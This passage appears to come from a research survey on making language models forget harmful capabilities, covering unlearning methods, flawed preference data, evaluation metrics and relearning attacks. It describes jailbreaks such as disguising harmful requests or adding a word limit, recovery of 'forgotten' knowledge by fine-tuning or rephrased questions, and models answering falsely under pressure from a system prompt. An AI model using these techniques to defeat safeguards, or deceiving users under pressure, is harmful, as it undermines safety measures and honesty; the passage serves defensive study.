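After gradient ascent, none of the four models gave a harmful answer to any of the 100 plain questions, but between 21% and 42% of the disguised versions still drew harmful answers. Sasaki and colleagues conclude from the models' internal activations that disguising a harmful question makes it look more like an ordinary instruction, which moves it outside the region that the forget set covers. Exclusive Unlearning also covers the region where disguised questions fall, because it forgets ordinary instructions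 too.

The retain data also affected how far the forgetting spread. With gradient ascent on the harmful examples and mathematics instead of medicine as the retain data, only 0.6% of the jailbreaks succeeded on Llama-3.2-1B and none succeeded on OLMo-2-1B. Perhaps mathematics problems have less in common with ordinary conversation than medical questions do, so training on them restores less of what the model should forget.

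The variety of the questions mattered more than the length of the answers. In the main experiment, the model wrote 64 tokens as the user and 128 as the assistant. Shortening the user's part to 16 tokens raised jailbreak success on Llama-3.2-1B from 0% to 33%, while shortening the assistant's part to 16 made almost no difference.

Exclusive Unlearning greatly reduces performance outside the chosen domain. In the medical experiment, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 0.4%, and its MMLU score fell from 44% to 23%, about the level of guessing. The method therefore suits a specialised assistant, not a general one. The forgetting was also not permanent, since fine-tuning on 400 ordinary examples raised attack success to about 40%. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them.

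### Searching for the model's own rare failures

The developer of a general assistant still has to find the harmful answers. A fixed list omits any that its compilers did not think of, and DPO makes a missing answer less likely only if the training generalises to it. Reinforcement learning draws fresh answers from the current model, but it finds fewer harmful ones to correct as they become rarer. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a batch of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing any. At that rate, a model that answers a billion queries will still produce about 100,000 harmful answers.

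Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues designed RePULSe, the method in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, for this problem. A second language model, the sampler, learns to write answers with a probability proportional to

current(y) × exp( −k × r(y) )

where current(y) is the answer's probability under the model in training, r(y) is its reward and k sets how strongly the sampler favours low rewards. Suppose 0.1% of the current model's answers are harmful and have a reward of −7, while the rest have a reward of 0. With k = 1, the formula multiplies the weight of the harmful answers by exp(7), or about 1,097, so they make up 52% of a perfect sampler's output.

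RePULSe trains a sampler with a forward KL loss, which penalises the sampler for missing any kind of low-reward answer. It applies gradient ascent to the answers the sampler finds, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maintains the average reward. The sampler keeps training as the main model changes, so the harmful examples stay up to date.

Zhao and colleagues first used a task small enough for exact calculation, in which DistilGPT2 added two tokens to "This man is a". Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly reduced the total probability of a list of mostly swear words, then made little further progress. RePULSe reduced it much further with almost the same average reward. With Llama-3.2-1B and an even smaller model, RePULSe also achieved a better balance between average reward and rare bad answers, despite making half as many updates to the main model. It did better than a version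 that looked for bad answers in the main model's own samples, which supports using a separate sampler.

The search still depends on the reward model and the prompts. The larger experiments used the same reward model to guide training and to identify bad test answers, so both training and testing would have missed a harmful answer that it scored highly. The sampler finds new answers only to the prompts it is given. A well-trained model may also produce too few bad answers for the sampler to learn from, and a good sampler for a powerful model would be dangerous if someone stole it.

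### Preference pairs with the wrong label

A dataset can reward the wrong answers even when it includes the right questions. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found an example in OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developer, AllenAI, publishes the training data and intermediate versions. Before DPO, the seven-billion-weight model almost always refused harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused the plain requests but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Goodfire's own account of the work, also titled *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, reports that adding the word limit to a request to spread false information about a competitor raised compliance from 0% to 95%. Across 120 such prompts, the average was 7.63%.

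Nobody introduced this behaviour deliberately. To build the 378,341 preference pairs, AllenAI collected answers from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The answer with the highest grade became the preferred one, and a random choice from the others became the rejected one. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request that the rejected answer refused.

Xiao and Aranguri traced the behaviour to such pairs using the activations of the model before DPO. For each pair, they subtracted the average activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. They calculated a similar difference between harmful and safe answers to 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour, averaged it over the prompts, and ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of their differences matched that of this average. They then removed the highest-ranked pairs, or swapped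 their labels, and repeated the whole DPO training. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after retraining when the pairs were chosen by this probe, by an automatic judge that compared the toxicity of the two answers, or at random.

| Pairs changed | Removed: probe | Removed: judge | Removed: random | Swapped: probe | Swapped: judge | Swapped: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.13 | 3.48 | 6.78 | 6.38 | 6.89 | 7.68 |
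| 12,000 | 3.30 | 3.90 | 8.18 | 6.33 | 4.63 | 5.16 |
| 30,000 | 2.86 | 3.61 | 6.67 | 1.66 | 3.73 | 4.96 |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with the probe lowered the harmful rate by 63%, and swapping their labels lowered it by 78%. These results come from retraining, so they are much stronger evidence than a correlation between data and behaviour. But swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate by 35%, so part of the benefit of swapping did not depend on finding the right pairs. For small removals, the simple toxicity judge worked better than the probe, and using it to remove under 1% of the data more than halved the harmful rate.

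Some of the 20 source models contributed far more than their share of the suspect pairs. Removing every pair with an answer from the four models that a variant of the probe ranked worst reduced the harmful rate to 1.17%. Those four produced about a quarter of all the preferred answers, so this removed much more data. Xiao and Aranguri report no random removal of the same size for comparison, and their retraining experiments cover only one behaviour in one model.

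### Style as a substitute for safety

Even correctly labelled pairs can teach a model style rather than safety if the safe answers share a style that the harmful ones lack. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by keeping the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and changing the source of the answers. They trained six models of seven or eight billion weights with DPO, then attacked them with jailbreaks.

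Models were safest when trained on pairs of their own answers, with a reward model choosing the preferred one. They were least safe when the rejected answer was their own but the preferred answer came from a human-labelled dataset, a larger model or GPT-4o. With GPT-4o's answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could easily tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to imitate superficial features of the preferred answers instead of learning what makes an answer safe.

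In these direct pairings, nobody checked that the GPT-4o answer was the safer one. If both answers refuse, they differ only in style. Bad labels may explain part of the failure, but probably not all of it. When a reward model chose both answers from a pool of several models' answers, the trained models were safer than with direct pairings, but still less safe than when trained on their own answers.

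Razin and colleagues found the opposite danger, in which pairs of very similar answers made refusals less likely. The two results are compatible if the answers in a good pair differ clearly in whether they comply with the request but match in length, format and source. RLCD uses nearly identical prompts for the same purpose.

### Harmless questions near the boundary

Preference data can also teach a model to refuse too much. In one of the five OLMo 2 pairs that most strongly opposed the harmful behaviour, the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected response was a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. The probe ranked this pair alongside refusals of explicit sexual content, which suggests that the probe measured compliance in general as well as harm.

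XSTest measures false refusals using safe prompts that models tend to refuse. DPO had lowered OLMo 2's score from 14.4 to 6.8, so the training that made the model comply with disguised requests also made it refuse fewer safe ones. The score rose to 9.2 after Xiao and Aranguri removed the probe's top 30,000 pairs and to 11.2 after they swapped them. Swapping random pairs raised it almost as much, to 10.8, and the margins of error are about two points. Indiscriminate relabelling may therefore explain most of the increase. None of these experiments added or removed only harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, so they do not measure how many false refusals such questions would prevent.

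Work on lying provides more direct evidence for including harmless examples. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, collected questions that two 32-billion-weight reasoning models answered truthfully when asked plainly but falsely under pressure. The pressure was often a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that told the model to agree with the user. Training the models to give the same answers under pressure as when asked plainly removed almost all the deception, but the models also began to ignore harmless instructions in the system prompt and to reveal secrets it told them to keep. This loss did not show up in the deception rate or in standard capability benchmarks.

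Tang and Khanna fixed the problem with two changes to the data, both of which were needed. They added a short passage to the reasoning in each target answer, in which the model acknowledges the pressure and decides not to give in to it. They also added harmless system-prompt tasks to the retain set, such as following a format, playing a character or keeping a secret. Deception on new questions fell from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5%, while the models followed system prompts and kept secrets about as well as before.

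## Studies of the measures: perplexity, benchmark scores and lost capability

Researchers compare unlearning methods using two kinds of score, one for what the model has forgotten and one for what it can still do (its utility). A badly damaged model can score well on both. The models that Tang and Khanna trained to stop deceiving also stopped following harmless system prompts, and standard capability tests did not detect the loss.

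### Perplexity and KL divergence

The utility score that takes the least compute is perplexity on held-out text, meaning ordinary text the model did not see in training. Perplexity depends on an average over all tokens, so a severe loss on a few of them hardly changes it. Suppose one token in a hundred becomes a hundred times less likely and the others stay the same. The average negative log-probability rises by log(100)/100, or 0.046, and perplexity rises by a factor of exp(0.046), or only 4.7%. But if those tokens are the names of viruses in a biology text, the model is now of little use to a virologist. Small gains on the other tokens can cancel even this rise in perplexity, as happens here if each of the other 99 becomes 4.8% more likely.

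KL divergence from the reference model does not have this second problem, because the divergence at each position is never negative, so gains cannot cancel losses. But averaging can still hide a large divergence at one position. If the reference gives the affected token a probability of 0.9 and the new model gives it 0.009, the divergence at that position is about 3.9 nats, but the average over a hundred positions is only 0.039 if the other 99 are unchanged. Researchers could expose such damage by reporting the largest divergences as well as the average. A high divergence doesn't prove that an ability is lost, since a change of style also raises it.

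Some researchers instead use perplexity to score the text that the trained model writes, as measured by another model. A low value means the text is predictable. This measure cannot detect harm, because fluent instructions for making a toxin can score as well as harmless ones. Repetitive text also scores well, as it may have in the UniDetox experiments. A high value does not necessarily mean that the model has lost capability. UNDIAL made a model's text much less predictable but hardly changed its question-answering scores.

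### Tests of knowledge, writing and refusals

In the usual form of MMLU, a program compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D and takes the most likely as its answer. The model writes no text, so the test cannot detect gibberish or refusals. The overall score is also an average, which can hide a large loss in one subject. If all 57 subjects had the same number of questions, a fall in virology from 60% to the guessing level of 25% would lower the overall score by only 0.6 points.

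Open-ended tests such as GSM8K, MT-Bench and IFEval require the model to write its answers. IFEval checks whether the model follows instructions. False refusals need a separate test, such as XSTest, because a model that wrongly but politely refuses a request can still write fluently.

TOFU combines its utility scores so that one low score reduces the total more than it would reduce an ordinary mean. *Replay What Matters* (2026) describes the total as the harmonic mean of nine scores, from three measures applied to each of three groups: the remaining invented writers, real writers and world facts. If eight scores are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.45. Each score is itself an average over many questions, so this helps only when the damage is large enough to lower one of the nine.

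### Harmful answers and multiple-choice scores

The most direct measure of forgetting is the share of answers that a classifier or a second language model labels harmful. *SOUL* (2024), for example, used an automatic toxicity classifier on answers to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. Gibberish counts as harmless, so a model too damaged to write coherently can get a perfect score. The measure is also imprecise on small samples. If none of 50 answers is harmful, the true rate on similar prompts could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

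On multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, the target is the score a model would get by guessing. For the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, random guessing gives a score between 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time. NPO's 26% is therefore consistent with guessing, while *CALIBURN*'s 28.4% is slightly above that range. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, because a model may need to recognise the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

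### Forget quality

TOFU's forget quality, which compares the unlearned model with the retrained one, starts from a ratio for each question about the forgotten writers:

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the correct answer

The correct answer here is a paraphrase of the one used in training, and the program adjusts every probability for the answer's length. If a model gives the correct answer an adjusted probability of 0.5 and the wrong ones an average of 0.1, the ratio of wrong to correct is 0.2, which suggests that the model retains the fact. The ratio should be closer to 1 for a model without that knowledge.

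*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) explains that forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models. The test measures the share of each model's ratios that fall below each possible value, and takes the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose the largest gap is 0.2, with 70% of the unlearned model's ratios below 0.8 and 50% of the retrained model's. On the task of forgetting 1% of the writers, which has 40 questions, the p-value is about 0.4, well above the passing threshold of 0.05. On the 10% task, which has 400 questions, the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. A small forget set therefore makes a passing score easier to get.

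Papers also report forget quality on different scales. *SOUL* defines it as 1 minus the p-value of a test that compares the forget set with the retain set, so a score of 0.9 corresponds to a p-value of 0.1. Maini and colleagues, who introduced the measure, expected even a network with random weights to get a high p-value, since it contains no information about the writers. Forget quality is therefore meaningful only alongside a utility score.

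Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, showed that the p-value can improve without any forgetting. They used gradient ascent to make LLaMA-3.1-8B forget 1% of the writers. The base-10 logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still recited some of the answers it was meant to forget word for word. The paraphrases had become less likely, but the original answers had not. The final p-value was still far below the 0.05 needed to pass, so this example shows only that partial improvements can be misleading.

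Their alternative, FADE, samples 100 answers per question from each model instead of using a fixed list, and adds the KL divergences in both directions. By this measure, unlearning moved many of the models further from the retrained model. FADE requires a retrained model, which developers rarely have for real hazardous knowledge.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested 12 measures on models whose knowledge was known. They trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on data that included the facts about the forgotten writers, and 30 on similar data without them. For each measure, they calculated how often a model with the facts scored higher than one without, where 0.5 would be chance. The truth ratio scored 0.95. Extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer a model must see before it can complete the rest, scored 0.92. Word overlap with the correct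 answer scored only 0.79, because an answer can share most of its words with the correct one and still get the fact wrong.

Dorna and colleagues also checked whether the measures stayed reliable when they compressed or retrained the models, and then rated extraction strength best overall. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar check on a model that handles images and text. It found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test best distinguished the two groups of models, while fill-in-the-blank and classification tests did so relatively poorly. Both studies tested the forgetting of specific facts, so their rankings may not hold for a broad capability such as planning a cyberattack.

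### Twelve methods under two kinds of test

Multiple-choice tests are the standard measure for WMDP, so their weaknesses matter most there. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorted twelve methods into three families and compared them using both multiple-choice and open-ended tests. The researchers trained Llama-3 8B Instruct to forget the biology knowledge in WMDP. Two of them had also worked on SimNPO, one of the twelve methods.

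| Family | Aim of the training | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence-driven | Move predictions on the forget set away from the original model's | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM |
| Representation misalignment | Disrupt the internal activations for the forget set | RMU, RR, RMU+LAT, TAR |
| Rejection-based | Replace the answer with a refusal or a claim of ignorance | DPO, IDK+AP, ELM |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM, RMU+LAT and TAR add protection against later attempts to recover the removed knowledge. ELM is closest to contrastive distillation, because it trains the model to match the predictions it makes when given a prompt such as "As a novice in bioweapons".

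The multiple-choice measure of forgetting was accuracy on WMDP. In the open-ended version, the model wrote an answer and another model judged whether that answer implied the correct one. Each prompt included two sample answers, in the style of "C. tiger", to keep the model to the four options, so the test was only partly open-ended. The multiple-choice tests of utility were MMLU, TruthfulQA and MathQA, and the open-ended ones were IFEval and GSM8K.

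NPO and RMU reduced WMDP accuracy to 28% and 27%, about the level of guessing, but in different ways. On a question about a risk of synthesising RNA virus genomes, both models chose the same wrong letter. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated "@nate" and the RMU model produced an incoherent sentence. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had pushed the scores of all four letters close to zero and raised those of meaningless tokens. RMU had kept the letters' scores similar to those in the original model but changed their order.

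The open-ended utility tests showed more damage from NPO than from RMU, although Fan and colleagues describe the two methods' multiple-choice utility as similar. That description fits the average of the three multiple-choice tests better than it fits MMLU alone, where NPO scored 46% and RMU 60%, so some of the damage was already visible on MMLU. TAR, which builds on RMU, also did much worse than RMU on the open-ended tests, which suggests that its extra protection reduced utility.

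The open-ended tests changed the ranking of the families. Measured by WMDP accuracy, divergence-driven methods generally caused the most forgetting and rejection-based methods the least. When Fan and colleagues averaged the two kinds of test and considered forgetting and utility together, representation misalignment ranked first (its best method was RMU), rejection second (DPO) and divergence-driven training last (SimNPO).

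DPO benefited most from the change. Its MMLU score was not clearly better than those of the divergence-driven methods, so earlier researchers had seen no advantage in it. But its results on IFEval and GSM8K stayed close to the original model's. IDK+AP, which also trains the model to say that it doesn't know, lost much more utility. Fan and colleagues suspected that its loss raises the probability of refusals too aggressively, and training with DPO for a few epochs beforehand did reduce the damage.

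The ranking of the methods changed again when the treated models were attacked. Divergence-driven methods generally withstood further training on the forget set better than the other families, while RMU withstood training on unrelated tasks better than NPO. The divergence-driven methods also resisted jailbreaks better, but Fan and colleagues suggest that these models may have been too damaged to write out what they knew, so a good safety score can result from lost utility.

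### Knowledge holes

General tests can also miss damage because they cover the wrong topics. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model answered well before unlearning and badly afterwards. They excluded any question whose answer appeared in the forget set, so a failure could not count as intended forgetting.

They used three of their four methods to train Mistral-7B-Instruct on 50 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, with TruthfulQA as the retain set. These methods were gradient ascent with a KL penalty, NPO with ordinary training on the retain set, and LLMU, which combines gradient ascent, training on random answers and ordinary training on the retain set. For the fourth method, RMU, they used a published version of Zephyr-7B that had been trained to forget WMDP biology.

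Ko and colleagues had a language model write harmless questions close to the forget set, using keywords from the harmful examples. If an example described mixing two chemicals to make a bomb, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant gibberish or an incomplete answer. None of the original models' answers scored 1.

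| Method | Nearby questions: average score | Nearby answers scoring 1 | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 6.7 → 5.5 | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 6.7 → 5.1 | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| NPO with retain training | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 6.7 → 6.0 | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 7.3 → 7.0 | 58.5% → 57.4% |

MMLU fell by at most 2.3 points, even for the model that failed on three-quarters of the nearby questions. The damage was easier to see on MT-Bench, where scores dropped clearly for both gradient ascent methods. The KL penalty was evidently not enough to protect text outside the retain set, and its formula would suggest this limit. But the experiment does not show that the penalty made the damage worse, because LLMU differed from the first method in using random answers as well as in its retain loss.

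Ko and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write harmless questions that the unlearned models would answer badly. For RMU, 98.7% of the answers to these questions scored 1. This search kept only questions that the model had already failed, so the figure does not measure how often it fails in ordinary use. The search was more useful for showing which topics the failures affected. For the three PKU-SafeRLHF methods, the failures extended to cooking, folklore and entertainment. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom was edible, one model just repeated the word "here". For RMU, the failures stayed close to virology and vaccines.

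Repairing the holes was difficult. When Ko and colleagues used a KL loss to train the LLMU model to match the original on the questions they had found, its score on nearby questions recovered to 7.2, but 90% of its answers to the harmful prompts were harmful again. Ordinary training on the same questions restored the score to 7.5 and brought back only 10% of the harmful answers. In both cases, they found more holes when they searched again. Adding known holes to the retain set and repeating the unlearning also failed. Over three rounds, the score on nearby questions went from 3.5 to 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7.

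*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The test questions copied the form of the forgotten answers instead of their keywords, for example by asking for step-by-step instructions on a harmless topic. After RMU, answer quality fell by more than 79%, while scores on general image benchmarks fell only modestly. The study counted refusals of harmless questions separately from poor answers. Its own method, SPAR, kept over 98% of the original quality. SPAR was designed to protect general answer patterns like these, so it still needs testing on other kinds of knowledge holes.

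### Comparing methods fairly

When each method is represented by a single result, an effect of when training stopped can look like a difference between methods. Ko and colleagues trained their PKU-SafeRLHF models until no answer to the forget set was harmful. After 600 steps of the LLMU run, two of 50 answers (4%) were still harmful, and the score on nearby questions was 7.0. After 740 steps, no answer was harmful, but the score had fallen to 3.4. Most of the damage therefore came while training removed the last two harmful answers. A fair comparison requires running each method at several strengths, plotting forgetting against utility, and comparing utility at equal levels of forgetting. If two methods' curves cross, the better method depends on how much forgetting the developer needs.

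A fair comparison also requires tuning the methods equally. Fan and colleagues searched over settings for some of their twelve methods but took the settings for the others from an earlier paper, which may have affected the ranking. Dorna and colleagues gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU, then combined scores for forgetting, privacy and utility in a harmonic mean. The privacy score measures how hard it is to tell that the forgotten text was in the training data. The table shows five of these methods, and its last column gives the harmonic mean of the rounded forgetting and utility scores, leaving out privacy.

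| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Without the privacy score, GradDiff moves from last place to first. Privacy matters when a person has asked a company to delete their data, but much less when the aim is to remove knowledge of weapons. The model retrained without the data scored only 0.31 for forgetting, far below GradDiff. Researchers should therefore decide which scores matter, and how to combine them, before they see the results.

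The random seed, which determines details such as the order of the training data, can change the outcome considerably. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three seeds, training all the weights instead of a small added set. The average score on nearby questions fell from 7.3 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. In their main table, LLMU and NPO differ by only 0.2 points on the same questions, so a different seed could easily reverse their order. Each point on a trade-off curve therefore needs several training runs, with the spread reported alongside the average.

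## Recovery tests: whether the capability comes back

A model that scores at chance on WMDP after unlearning may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped using it. Recovery tests are meant to distinguish these cases by retraining the model slightly or changing the questions, then measuring how much of the capability returns. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used NPO to unlearn the biology knowledge in WMDP from Zephyr-7B-beta. After they fine-tuned the unlearned model for one pass over 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set, it again gave harmful answers similar to the original model's.

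The examples are probably too few to contain all the facts in the test, so much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. But they came from the forget set, so the model may have learned some of it again from them. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this objection to unlearning tests in general. Many of these tests add information to the model, which makes it hard to separate what the model already knew from what it learned during the test.

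### Testing on facts that cannot be inferred

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a relearning test that avoids this problem. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune it on four-fifths of them, and measure its accuracy on the remaining fifth. They choose facts that don't help the model guess one another. For example, knowing the dates of other twentieth-century events doesn't reveal whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If accuracy on the held-out facts rises, the fine-tuning cannot have taught the model those facts, so it must have restored access to knowledge that was still in the model.

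The choice of facts matters because a model can often infer a missing fact from related ones. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that a model can do this even when it has low confidence in the related facts that remain.

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. If the true answer to a question had been different, and the training data had said so, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. In symbols,

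I( U(θ); Y ) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning, U(θ) the weights afterwards, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. High accuracy on the held-out facts shows that this quantity is above zero.

As a control, they generated random names and birth years that the model had never seen and trained it on four-fifths of them. Its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. A score somewhat above 25% is expected, because they reported the best of several training settings and the margin of error was about five points. The retraining therefore taught the model almost nothing about the held-out birth years.

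The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts that it had learned in pretraining: dates of historical events, MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones taken out. Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain text but used multiple-choice questions for the retraining (628 questions) and the test (157). To express the result, they divided the treated model's accuracy by that of the original model after the same retraining:

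recovery rate = accuracy of treated model after retraining / accuracy of original model after retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. This rate overstates the share of the knowledge that survived, because guessing also scores points. Suppose the original model gets 60% and the treated one gets 52.8%, which is a recovery rate of 88%. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still get 25% by guessing, a rate of 42%. Counting only points above 25%, the treated model has recovered 27.8 of 35, or 79%.

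The retain term does not explain this recovery. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, retraining still restored most of the forgotten dates. It often did so even when they unlearned without a retain term. A KL penalty can obstruct forgetting, as it did in the *CALIBURN* experiments, but dropping it evidently still leaves the capability suppressed rather than removed.

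They also checked that the test can detect knowledge that is certainly still in the model. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some of the birthdays but not others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the other hidden ones to 83%.

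Unlike in the other tests, some unlearning methods resisted recovery when the model had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient ascent with a retain term and after training on wrong answers, although it stayed high after RMU. If the original model could answer almost every question, a rate below 35% is about the level of a model that never saw the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. They tested only one such dataset. If the pattern holds, benchmarks such as TOFU, which add their facts by fine-tuning, will make unlearning look more robust than it is for real hazardous knowledge.

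A low recovery rate would not prove that unlearning had removed the facts. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also cannot measure a broad skill such as programming, which does not divide into independent facts.

### Recovery by questioning alone

Retraining requires access to the weights. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested what a user can recover with questions alone. Microsoft Research presented the study to a wider audience in November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

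Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the invented writers in TOFU and applied six unlearning methods. Two of these change only the prompt. Their forget quality was 0.27 and 0.41 when the model had to forget two writers and close to zero when it had to forget twenty, so they were left out of the recovery test. The remaining four were NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which penalises the answers to be forgotten and also trains the model on plausible alternatives.

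The recovery test covered 40 questions about two writers. A second language model reworded each question in eight styles, such as role play or a claim of authority, and tried again if the first wording failed. A judge model then scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Recovered, average of eight styles | Recovered, direct request | Recovered, multiple choice |
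|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |

The model without unlearning produced 87.5% of the answers, so by this measure the treatments protected very little. Direct requests, which barely changed the original question, worked about as well as the average style. The gap between the two kinds of score therefore comes less from clever questioning than from the forget quality test, which compares the probabilities of fixed answers and is easy to pass with only 40 questions.

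The recovery rates are probably too high. One of the researchers checked ten responses without seeing the scores and disagreed with the judge on three. In two of these, the judge had counted an invented answer as a recovery. For example, it gave a score of 0.739 to a response that described a florist and a game developer as an architect and a journalist. The judge's scores correlated strongly with word overlap (0.924), but word overlap was a weaker measure than the truth ratio in Dorna and colleagues' tests.

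The study also reports no baseline rate from a model that never learned about the two writers. Such a model could guess some of the answers, such as the birthplace of a writer named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and repeated attempts would give it more chances. But the NPO model also reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how one writer's parents had influenced his style, which is very unlikely to be a guess. The results show that a model with near-perfect forget quality can still recite what it was meant to forget, but they don't show how often this happens.

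Translating the questions into seven other languages, without otherwise rewording them, recovered only 33 answers in 1,116 attempts. Gupta and colleagues counted these answers using a word-overlap threshold they had not checked against human judgement, so the figure is not comparable with the rates in the table. Both tests cover one small model and two fictitious people, and Gupta and colleagues do not claim the rates carry over to larger models or real information.

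### Similar wording

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a few examples can restore many facts. One is that the relearning data resembles the forgotten text. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, found that data on the same topic restored more than data on other topics, but Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that BLUR trained on the datasets for different numbers of steps. When they equalised the steps and took the best result from each run, most of the difference disappeared. After a model had unlearned the Harry Potter books, even meaningless filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the characters.

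Yoon and colleagues used TOFU to test whether relearning depends on the topic of the training questions or on their wording. They applied three unlearning methods to remove information about ten writers, then tested the model by asking for each writer's full name, given details such as a date and place of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same writers, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other contained questions about the full names of different writers, worded almost the same as the test questions. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on the first set restored none of the names, even though its questions contained them. Training on the second set restored them within a few updates. Since the second set did not contain the missing names, the names must still have been in the weights.

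This happened because every answer began with a stock phrase like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning reduced the probability of that phrase more than that of the name after it. Relearning on other writers restored the phrase, and the name came back with it. The same effect may have helped Deeb and Roger's retraining, because their retraining and test questions were both multiple-choice.

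The proposed remedy is to paraphrase the forget questions before unlearning, so that training cannot succeed by suppressing one phrase. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases. This lowered the similarity between the forget questions and the second relearning set from 0.45 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. After 50 steps of unlearning with the paraphrases, the names did not return. The average utility score for the remaining writers was 0.31, compared with 0.16 without paraphrasing. Both scores are low, so general damage to the model may partly explain why the names did not return.

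The main experiment also reused the earlier relearning questions, which no longer resembled the forget set after it was paraphrased. Relearning questions written in the style of the paraphrases would be a stronger test. Yoon and colleagues found that models trained to refuse, for example with DPO, were far more vulnerable to relearning on similar wording than models treated with unlearning methods.

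### Several layers of suppression

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, propose that ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism that inhibits all the forgotten facts, so fine-tuning on any of them switches it off for the rest.

Their method tries to create several suppression mechanisms by dividing the forget set into parts, say A, B and C, and unlearning them in stages. In the first stage the model unlearns A while training to keep B and C, so it needs a mechanism specific to A. Next it unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally it unlearns all three. If someone later retrains the model on C, this should switch off only the last mechanism, leaving A and B suppressed. Retraining on A should switch off all three, so the method protects earlier parts against retraining on later ones, but not the reverse.

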